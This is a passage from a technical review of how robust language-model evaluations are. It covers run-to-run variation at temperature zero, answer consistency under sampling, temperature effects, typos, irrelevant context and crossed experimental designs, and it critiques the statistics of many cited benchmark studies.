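They also ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and its output was the same every time. This suggested that the serving software caused the variation, which the later work on batches confirmed. The models they tested are now old, but newer models still vary between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail across two identical runs of M2.7 at temperature zero, and 12.7% did so for GLM-5.

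Hardware and number formats also affect results. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, equivalent to fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. Two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME. Calculating in the 32-bit format FP32 removed nearly all of the variation but required more memory and computation. To reduce memory use, the researchers built a tool that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

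### How often models repeat their answers when sampled

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A question counted as consistent if the model chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten, whether or not it was correct.

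The table shows results on MMLU-Redux for two small models and two larger ones.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent questions | Accuracy on consistent questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
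| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept almost all of its accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%.

Accuracy on the consistent questions rose with temperature because fewer questions passed the stricter consistency test, not because the models' knowledge improved. At a temperature of 0.3, an answer with only a fairly modest lead in probability can be consistent, since the low temperature widens the lead. At 1.0, only answers with a very large lead stay the same across ten draws, and on MMLU-Redux those were usually correct.

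The filter can lower accuracy when a model often repeats the same wrong answer. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, was consistent on 75% of the questions but right on only a third of those, slightly below its overall accuracy of 37%. At 0.7, its consistent answers were right 20% of the time, compared with 33% overall.

Pinhanez and colleagues treat at least nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to 99% reliability, which is too generous because an answer with a probability of 90% passes the same test 74% of the time. They also report that small models were consistent on an average of 69% of MMLU-Redux questions at a temperature of 0.3. However, they exclude the weakest model, which was consistent on 24%, as an outlier. They also count one set of results twice, since the published rows for two IBM models of different sizes are identical at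 every temperature. The corrected average, with the weakest model included and the duplicate removed, is 63%.

Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mainly a problem of small models, because three larger models, including Mixtral-8x7B, answered 98% to 99% of questions consistently. But in the tests by Atil and colleagues, Mixtral-8x7B gave ten identical answers to only 7% of college mathematics questions, even at temperature zero. College mathematics is harder than the average MMLU subject, and requiring ten identical answers out of ten is stricter than requiring nine. Answer length probably matters too, since Pinhanez and colleagues asked for just a letter. A large model can also become inconsistent at a high enough temperature. In the two demonstration studies of *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the rate at which Mistral Large repeated its output fell from 97%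 to 83% in one study and from 91% to 61% in the other as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

Many recent models lose little or no accuracy when the temperature rises from 0 to 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of fully correct answers changed by less than half a percentage point, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

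Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports results on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. The scores of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, while the score of Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 54% to 42%. The other models also got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning first. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer changed by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score of the older Falcon-7B dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

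Accuracy can fall sharply at temperatures above 1. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, six of them lost between 17 and 38 points from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. Both groups included newer models, with Qwen3.5-9B among the fragile ones and Gemma-4-E4B among the robust ones. Each task had only 50 questions, so the losses are uncertain (by about 10 points either way for Llama-3.1-8B) and the boundary between the two groups is not sharp.

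In the fragile models, the share of replies that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. La Rosa had another model label a sample of the replies without showing it their temperatures. Among the sampled Llama-3.1 replies that hit the length limit, all those generated at temperature 1.3 were labelled incoherent, while all those at 0.7 were labelled sensible but cut off.

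Long answers may degrade most because each additional token is another chance to draw a nonsensical one. If that chance is 0.1% at each step, a 400-token answer contains at least one nonsensical token about a third of the time. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 1%, almost every such answer contains one. Developers can prevent this with truncation, which discards the least probable tokens before each draw. La Rosa tried several truncation methods on four of the six fragile models. At a temperature of 1.3, the best method for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation brought no clear gain where accuracy was already steady.

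Temperature tests within the usual range show how concentrated a model's answers are, while tests far above it show at what temperature the text becomes incoherent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used settings of 0.2 and 0.6, which are well inside the usual range, so a model that passes their test may still produce incoherent text at 1.3. However, few developers would run a question-answering product at that setting.

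### Testing models that have no temperature setting

Reasoning models dropped the temperature setting before most other models did. Microsoft's documentation, which covers o3 and o4-mini, lists temperature among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. However, a user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning effort is "none". A tester who uses that setting measures the model without its reasoning, so the result may not apply to the model with reasoning on.

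Some services ignore the temperature setting instead of rejecting it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, does this with Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who sends a temperature of zero gets no error message and might publish results for a setting that was never applied.

The usual substitute is to run the same prompt several times at the default settings. *GateTruth* (2026), a chip design benchmark, ran three Claude models three times each on 60 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the two extra rounds cost $5.63. *LED-BENCH* (2026), on engineering drawings, reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 3.0 points over three runs each of GPT-5.5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of the GPT-5.6 versions scored 54.2%, 53.8% and 50.0%. Three runs estimate the spread only roughly, but they are enough to show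 that a 2-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one model is better.

As with paraphrases, the average score can stay steady while individual answers change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, includes five repeats with ten locally run models. The average score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points between repeats, yet 17.5% of individual task results changed between pass and fail at least once.

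Testers can also vary reasoning effort, but this does not replace a temperature test. Higher effort gives the model more computation, which developers expect to improve its answers. Comparing low and high effort therefore shows how much the extra computation helps, but reveals little about how uncertain the model was at either level.

### Separating the effect of a perturbation from chance

Running each configuration only once mixes the effect of a perturbation with chance. On the question where the model answers A with 55% probability, one run of the original prompt and one run of a paraphrase would disagree 49.5% of the time even if the paraphrase had no effect.

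Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. Let p be the probability of A with the original prompt and q the probability with the paraphrase, and suppose B is the only other answer. The chance that two runs disagree is:

```
different prompts:              between = p(1 - q) + q(1 - p)
same prompt (average of both):  within  = p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)

between - within = (p - q)^2
```

If the paraphrase raises A from 55% to 75%, two runs disagree 47.5% of the time when their prompts differ and 43.5% of the time, on average, when they use the same prompt, so the paraphrase adds only 4 points of disagreement. A tester who runs each prompt once sees only the 47.5% and might attribute all of it to the wording.

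Running everything at temperature zero removes most of the randomness but distorts the measured effect. A paraphrase that lowers the probability of answer A from 51% to 49% flips the greedy answer and counts as a failure, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the answer unchanged and goes unnoticed.

Testers should run every configuration several times, including the original prompt, and compare the disagreement between configurations with the disagreement within them. On a single question, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 75% at the 5% significance level requires about 85 runs of each prompt. An average over a whole benchmark requires far fewer, because chance differences on individual questions largely cancel when the disagreement within configurations is subtracted from the disagreement between them. INS, which uses absolute changes, still needs the noise-floor correction.

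*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) estimates how many repeats are worthwhile. Zhou and Wen ran 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts, five times each, and separated the variance due to random sampling from the variance due to the choice of problems. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because most of the uncertainty came from having just 99 problems. But two or three runs were enough to estimate how much of the variation came from random sampling, which can't be estimated from single runs, however many problems are added.

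## Experiments that add noise or irrelevant text

Noise changes the characters in a prompt without changing the question. Its effect depends largely on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model receives it. A common word such as "plants" is usually a single token. The misspelling "plnats" is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the model receives several smaller pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data. Noise can replace some of the question's tokens in this way, or it can leave them intact and add others around them.

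| Kind of noise | Plant question with this noise | Effect on the tokens | Situation it should simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Which gas do plnats take in" | Misspelt words break into unfamiliar pieces | Fast or careless typing |
| Spacing and capitals | "WHICH GAS DO  PLANTS TAKE IN" | The same letters produce different tokens, and extra spaces add more | Caps lock, hurried messages, faulty formatting |
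| Pasted debris | "Which gas do p1ants take in 14/32" | Some words break up, and leftovers such as page numbers add tokens | Text copied from scans, web pages or emails |
| Random strings | "x7Qd0 vvK2 Which gas do plants take in" | The question's tokens survive next to many short pieces | Identifiers, tracking codes, encoded data |
| Long irrelevant text | Several pages about something else, then the question | The question's tokens survive behind thousands of others | Long conversations, search results, log files |

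### Typing errors

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built a program that imitates keyboard errors and leaves numbers untouched. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and science questions. Replacing letters at random lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9% of its original value, compared with 5.0% for hitting a neighbouring key, 2.8% for swapping two adjacent letters and 0.9% for dropping a space.

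Even without typos, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong when the researchers ran the same questions twice with greedy decoding. The batching and rounding effects described in the previous section caused these changes.

Accuracy stayed almost level until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell quickly. With an error in every word, the models lost 30 to 40 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Putting three errors in each word was about twice as damaging when 20% of the words were affected as putting one error in each word when 50% were, presumably because a reader can still guess a word with one wrong letter.

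Hu and colleagues also tested imitations of dictated speech. Across all the changes they tried, the share of original tokens that survived predicted the drop in performance well (a correlation of 0.79), while the share of new tokens predicted it poorly. But token survival doesn't fully explain the drop. With the same share of characters changed, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by 2.4, although all of these edits usually break up a word's token. Models apparently recover a word more easily when all its letters are still there.

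Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found much larger losses, in the opposite order. They changed one character in 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced characters with neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped characters.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because this second experiment allowed swaps in numbers. If "24 apples" becomes "42 apples", the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. On problems the models had solved without noise, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they involved a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Altered numbers are less likely to explain the 13 to 20 points the models lost on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

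Estimates of the effect also vary within the same study. Swapping characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 28 points in the main experiment, but by only 1 point in a second experiment on 500 of these problems at the same error rate. The effect also depends on which words contain the errors. On mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, swaps in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the padding.

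The two studies also found different effects of reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 mathematics problems. Random letter replacements lowered its score by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. In the tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's average score over four benchmarks by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 with it. Altered numbers may penalize a model that works through each problem carefully, but only one of the four benchmarks is mathematical, so they would explain the whole difference only if reasoning increased the loss on that benchmark by almost 22 points.

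Correcting the text first can lower accuracy. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct misspelt passages before answering yes-or-no questions about them, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote content that the questions depended on.

Results also depend on the program that generates the typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator that follows the keyboard layouts of 12 languages and leaves numbers unchanged. People judged about 10 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with 5 of 15 from a generator that ignores keyboard layout. The table shows the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4b on mathematics problems, averaged over four languages.

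| Source of the typos | 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude generator | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| Keyboard-layout generator | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

The researchers describe their generator as between the other two in difficulty, but it is usually the mildest, since the model scored highest with it in 12 of the 15 comparisons they report. The Wikipedia edits are harder than pure typos because they also include some words with a different meaning.

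Languages with other writing systems need their own tests. Japanese typists enter sounds and choose from characters the software suggests, so a typical error is a wrong word that sounds the same as the intended one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), such errors lowered average accuracy from 60.9% by only 0.4 percentage points, while wrong characters lowered it substantially.

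### Spacing, capitals and patient messages

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) gave an early example of sensitivity to spacing. It tested GPT-3.5 on 11,000 questions from 11 classification tasks, with a single space added to the beginning or the end of each prompt. Adding the space in either position changed more than 500 answers. Accuracy was 78.6% without the space and 78.5% or 78.4% with it, depending on the position, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

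The researchers set the temperature to zero to make the output deterministic, but later work showed that this does not guarantee determinism on a shared server. The 500 changes made up about 4.5% of the answers, and some might have appeared even if the researchers had sent the original prompts twice. In more recent tests, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of noise had modest effects. Removing capitals and punctuation lowered their models' performance by an average of 2.7%.

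Even modest effects can matter in medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 messages from patients by adding typos or whitespace or changing capitalization. These changes were meant to imitate patients who are less comfortable with technology or have limited English, as well as formatting faults in hospital software. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or other resource.

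The models answered each message three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they resampled the original message. Advice about managing at home changed in a further 7.0% of cases with typos, 6.4% with extra whitespace, 6.0% with lower case and 5.4% with capitals. Advice about tests and other resources changed by 0.3% to 2.1%. The errors could be dangerous, since lower case alone raised the rate of wrongly switching to home care by 4.6 percentage points.

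In a second experiment with 1,333 examination-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typos and 8.7 with whitespace when the models read the whole case at once. These figures are less convincing because seven very different edits, including swapping the patient's gender, each lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points in every format tested. Something else that all the altered runs had in common might have caused such similar losses.

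A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changed only the tone of the message and the patient's gender, but it also had ten physicians judge altered messages. On cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting these cases nearly guarantees that the physicians look consistent, but it also removes many edits that changed the medical meaning of the message. A study of typos would benefit from the same check, because a typo in a drug name or a dose can change the right advice.

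### Pasted debris

Text copied from a scanned document often contains recognition errors, such as "p1ants" for "plants". Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added simulated recognition errors to 100 mathematics problems and tested Llama-3.3-70B on them. At an error rate of 10%, accuracy fell from 95% on clean text to 91% with recognition errors and 79% with swapped characters, even though the recognition errors broke up more tokens. With twice as many recognition errors, accuracy was 93%. The researchers suggest that the pieces left by recognition errors resemble ones already familiar to the model, and that how unusual the pieces are matters more than how many tokens are broken.

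Web addresses, like those that Ribeiro and colleagues added to tweets in their invariance tests, are another common leftover.

### Random strings

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues added text to the end of an instruction and used the altered instruction for every question in a dataset. The additions were random strings of ten letters and digits, or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Random strings produced an average drop rate of 12% and empty phrases 11%. Misspellings produced 17% or 21%, depending on the method, and replaced words 31% or 33%. (The introduction gives 39% for replaced words, which the detailed results do not support.)

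*PromptRobust* searches for the changes that lower performance the most, so these figures do not show the effect of a typical string. They are also averages over very different models. Across all types of change, the drop rate was 69% for Vicuna-13B and 8% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was tested only on prompts built to mislead ChatGPT.

### Long irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues, whose INS and WTD scores appeared in the section on scoring, tested how irrelevant text affects results on individual questions, whereas earlier studies mostly tested whether it lowers average accuracy. They built a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight lower-case letters, and removed any that occur in English. From these they made ten contexts, each 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) long, and placed one in a separate message before the question. Pseudo-words are unrealistic,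 but they contain no facts that could help or mislead the model.

The study tested eight models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). It used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. At a temperature of 1, each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten contexts. Reasoning was off, or at the lowest setting for the two models where it can't be turned off.

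The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks. INS (the average change per question) and WTD (the average loss in the worst-hit tenth) include the noise correction.

| Model | Largest change in accuracy (points) | Largest INS (%) | Largest WTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
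| Grok 4.20 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1 is a good example of the main finding. Its overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points, and gains on other questions offset the loss. On average across the models, the most improved and most degraded tenths of MMLU-Pro questions together accounted for 88% of the total change.

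Gemini on GPQA had the highest INS, 13.6%, but it is a poorer example because accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so much of the change was visible in the average. Mistral had the highest WTD, 53.2%, on GPQA. That figure is based on only 19 questions, but Mistral also reached 47.3% on MMLU-Pro and 51.6% on SimpleQA, where the worst tenth contains 50 questions.

The noise correction probably made INS too low in at least one case. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected INS is 1.2%, but accuracy fell by 2.1 points, and an average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the net change.

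The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. Of the new errors, 62% on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes and 96% on SimpleQA were factual errors.

The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, which suggests that irrelevant text did not make certain questions harder for models in general. Sampling noise does not explain the lack of correlation, because each model had a repeatable pattern of its own. When the researchers split each model's runs in half at random, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. A tester therefore cannot use one model to find the questions on which another will fail.

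Adding text tended to change GPT-5.4's answers more on questions that it answered inconsistently without the text. The correlation was 0.21, about half the maximum that measurement noise would allow. This inconsistency did not predict whether the change would help or hurt, and ambiguous wording predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

### Reasoning and training

Letting a model reason before answering reduced the instability. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write out its steps, WTD on MMLU-Pro dropped by about two thirds, to 6.4%, and INS dropped to 1.3%. WTD on SimpleQA fell less, from 11.8% to 7.6%, as expected, since working through steps helps less when the model has to recall a fact. Low reasoning effort gave GPT-5.4 most of the benefit, and raising effort from medium to high did not lower WTD further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

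The main results therefore come from a mode that makes these models less steady. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, so the largest values in the table may overstate the problem for newer products.

The researchers also tracked instability during training, using open models, 500 MMLU questions and contexts of 1,000 tokens. In Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish intermediate versions, INS and WTD grew gradually during pretraining as accuracy improved. Some growth is expected, because a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. The effect of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, is more informative because instability increased substantially while accuracy barely changed.

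Two other model families showed the same pattern after the training that turns a base model into an assistant:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Change with irrelevant text (points) | INS (%) | WTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, assistant | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, assistant | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

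The Qwen assistant scores 1.3 points higher than its base model on plain questions. When irrelevant text precedes the question, the assistant scores 69.3% and the base model 71.5%, so someone who compared them only on clean prompts would choose the wrong model for prompts that contain irrelevant text.

The choice of training data may matter too. An early version of Olmo 3 had an INS of 6.5% after further training on question-and-answer data, and 5.2% after further training on mathematics and code instead, with similar accuracy. This compares only one training run of each kind.

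### Why one kind of noise cannot stand for all

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with three more realistic kinds of text: random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 unrelated questions. The conversation caused the highest INS on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Pseudo-words caused the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so no single kind of text was the most severe test across both benchmarks and both metrics.

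The different kinds of text also affected partly different questions. The average correlation between the changes they caused was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Sampling noise lowers these correlations, and correcting for it would raise them to about 0.44 and 0.39 if results for all four kinds of text were as repeatable as those for pseudo-words. Comparing every kind with the same set of plain answers would inflate the correlations, because a plain run that scored low by chance makes every kind look helpful. Even allowing for these effects, the overlap is only partial.

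Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability. The length of the noise also changes which questions it affects. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short noise therefore cannot identify the questions that will fail in a long conversation.

This limits what we can conclude from a robustness study that tests only one kind of noise. The 70-character strings that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues added to both ends of their prompts are probably tens of tokens each, and they leave the question's own tokens intact. A model that handles them well may still fail when a typo breaks up an important word, or when 20 pages of search results come before the question.

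Testers should choose the kinds of noise the product is likely to receive and report the results for each kind separately. A customer service chatbot needs tests with typos, missing capitals and long earlier conversations. A program that answers questions about scanned contracts needs tests with text recognition errors and irrelevant pages from other contracts. In both cases, testers should leave numbers and names unchanged, or work out the correct answer again after changing them.

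## Experiments that vary several settings at once

The experiments described so far mostly changed one kind of setting and kept the others fixed. In actual use, prompts tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, a customer may phrase a request unusually, make typing errors and paste in part of an email. Testing one change at a time cannot show whether the combined effect of these differences equals the sum of their separate effects.

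### Main effects and interactions

In a crossed design, the tester runs every combination of the settings. Suppose there are two wordings, each with and without random characters, and the model's accuracy is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 80% | 79% |
| Wording B | 79% | 60% |

A tester who starts from wording A without noise and makes one change at a time runs only three of the four cells. Each change lowers the score by 1 point, so the tester concludes that the model is robust. In the untested fourth cell, which combines both changes, the score drops by 20 points.

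The main effect of a setting is the change it causes in accuracy, averaged over the other settings. Noise lowers accuracy by 1 point with wording A and by 19 points with wording B, so its main effect is a loss of 10 points. The interaction is the difference between the two losses, 18 points. A main effect can be zero even when the setting matters a great deal, as it would be if noise raised accuracy by 10 points with wording A and lowered it by 10 with wording B.

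Crossing is expensive. With ten settings of two options each, changing one at a time takes 11 runs and a full crossing takes 1,024.

Researchers usually analyze a crossed test with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variance in scores among the settings and their combinations. Eta squared is the share that belongs to one setting or combination. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses six settings, which produce six main effects and 57 possible interactions. The 63 shares add up to 100%.

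Settings can also interact with the questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to grade language learners, distinguishes prompts that make every grade stricter from prompts that change which answers get the better grades. The paraphrase in the earlier 100-question example, which made eight correct answers wrong and corrected eight others, had no main effect but interacted strongly with the questions.

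Measuring such an interaction requires more than one run of each combination. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proves that with a single run per combination, the interaction of all the factors cannot be separated from random variation. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides variance between questions and perturbations, treats its figure for the perturbations as an upper bound.

### An early test with 96 setups

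Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, built a crossed test for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The model has to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The prompts combine seven choices with two options each:

- two or five examples
- an instruction template that scores well or one that scores badly
- one or the other of two templates that score about equally
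- example labels that are balanced or drawn at random
- examples that all have the same label, or not
- examples in the same template as the question, or in mixed templates
- examples from the same task, or from a different one (spotting duplicate questions)

Seven such choices would give 128 combinations. The test has 96, presumably because a set of examples cannot have balanced labels and a single label at once.

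Weber and colleagues tested eight models on 600 questions in every setup. Four were sizes of LLaMA and four were sizes of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% across setups. The researchers then compared each model's answers with and without each choice, holding the rest of the setup fixed, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The highest kappa for any choice and model was 0.75. The Alpaca models were more consistent than the LLaMA models, and only the Alpaca models became more consistent with size.

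Two features of the test make the models look worse. The researchers picked the two best and two worst of 15 templates after trying them on the same dataset and models, which almost guaranteed a large effect of template quality. Examples that all share one label, or that come from another task, also tell the model less about what to do, so a drop in accuracy with them is not purely a sign of instability.

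*Mind the instructions* (2023), by the same researchers, looked for interactions between settings. It added model size, instruction training and calibration (the "N/A" correction described earlier), which brought the number of setups to 1,536. Calibration lowered average accuracy for all but the smallest models, but it had eight significant interactions with other settings. With certain instructions and with examples from the other task, it gave the smallest models their highest accuracy. Testing calibration in only one setup could therefore have suggested either that it helps or that it hurts. The number of examples had few or no interactions, so the small average gain from using five instead of two should hold in most setups.

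### Three tests side by side

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), the study behind NVIDIA's leaderboard, varied three settings one at a time. One test used ten prompts. Another reordered the answer choices to put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B for every question, and so on. The third ran one prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7 with different random seeds. The study covered nine open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters and three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition problems) and AGIEval (questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT).

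The study's summary reports accuracy differences of up to 10% on MMLU-Pro from rewording and up to 6.1% on AGIEval from reordering the choices, but the detailed results include larger differences. Rewording changed one model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 15.2 points, and reordering changed Mistral Nemo's accuracy on AGIEval by 29.2 points. Mistral Nemo has 12 billion parameters. This reordering also measures a model's preference for certain letters, since a model that tends to choose A scores higher when every correct answer is A.

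One prompt scored so far below the others that the researchers left it out of most of their analysis and called it "a curious phenomenon". It tells the model to reply with only a single letter, but also to end with the sentence "The best answer is" followed by the letter. The scoring program looks for that sentence, so a model that replied with only a letter might get no credit. The prompt also discourages written reasoning, which several of the others request. Either of these problems could explain the drop, and both go beyond phrasing.

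The study's consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that match, whether or not they are correct. Unlike strict agreement, it does not fall just because the tester adds configurations, so the three tests are roughly comparable. These are the rates on MMLU-Pro for five of the models:

| Model | Ten prompts | Reordered choices | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
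| Mistral Large (123B) | 70.2% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

Changing the seed barely affected accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but the model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 73.4% of the questions. For Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-8B, resampling changed more answers than reordering the choices did.

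Qwen-2-7B nearly always repeated its answer when only the seed changed, but its answers matched across prompts less than half the time. The odd prompt, which the table apparently includes, does not explain this low agreement, because even if its answers had never matched those from the other nine prompts, those nine would have agreed with each other only 61% of the time. The model would therefore have ranked as the most consistent of the five in a test that varied only the sampling, but near the bottom in one that varied only the wording.

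Nalbandyan and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their results cannot show whether rewording does more damage when the answer choices are also reordered.

### Tables in 35 versions

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, varied two settings together on questions about tables. They wrote each table as text in seven formats, such as HTML, CSV and JSON. They also either left the table unchanged or altered it in one of four ways (swapping rows, swapping columns, turning rows into columns, or adding empty rows). Combining the formats and arrangements gave 35 versions of each question. They ran 14 models on about 100 questions from each of ten datasets, for about $2,400 in total.

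For each question, *The Mighty ToRR* subtracts the worst score across the 35 versions from the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap averaged 0.30 for the steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet no format was best overall, and rearranging the tables changed the models' average scores by only about 0.03. An appendix notes that such averages can mislead because gains and losses cancel, so it also reports the average absolute change.

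A few averages did change a lot. Llama-3.1-405B's score varied by 0.23 across formats on one fact-checking dataset, while the typical variation for a model and dataset was 0.05. Some rearrangements may also have changed the right answer, for example to a question about the first entry in a table, though the researchers' limited checks suggest this was rare.

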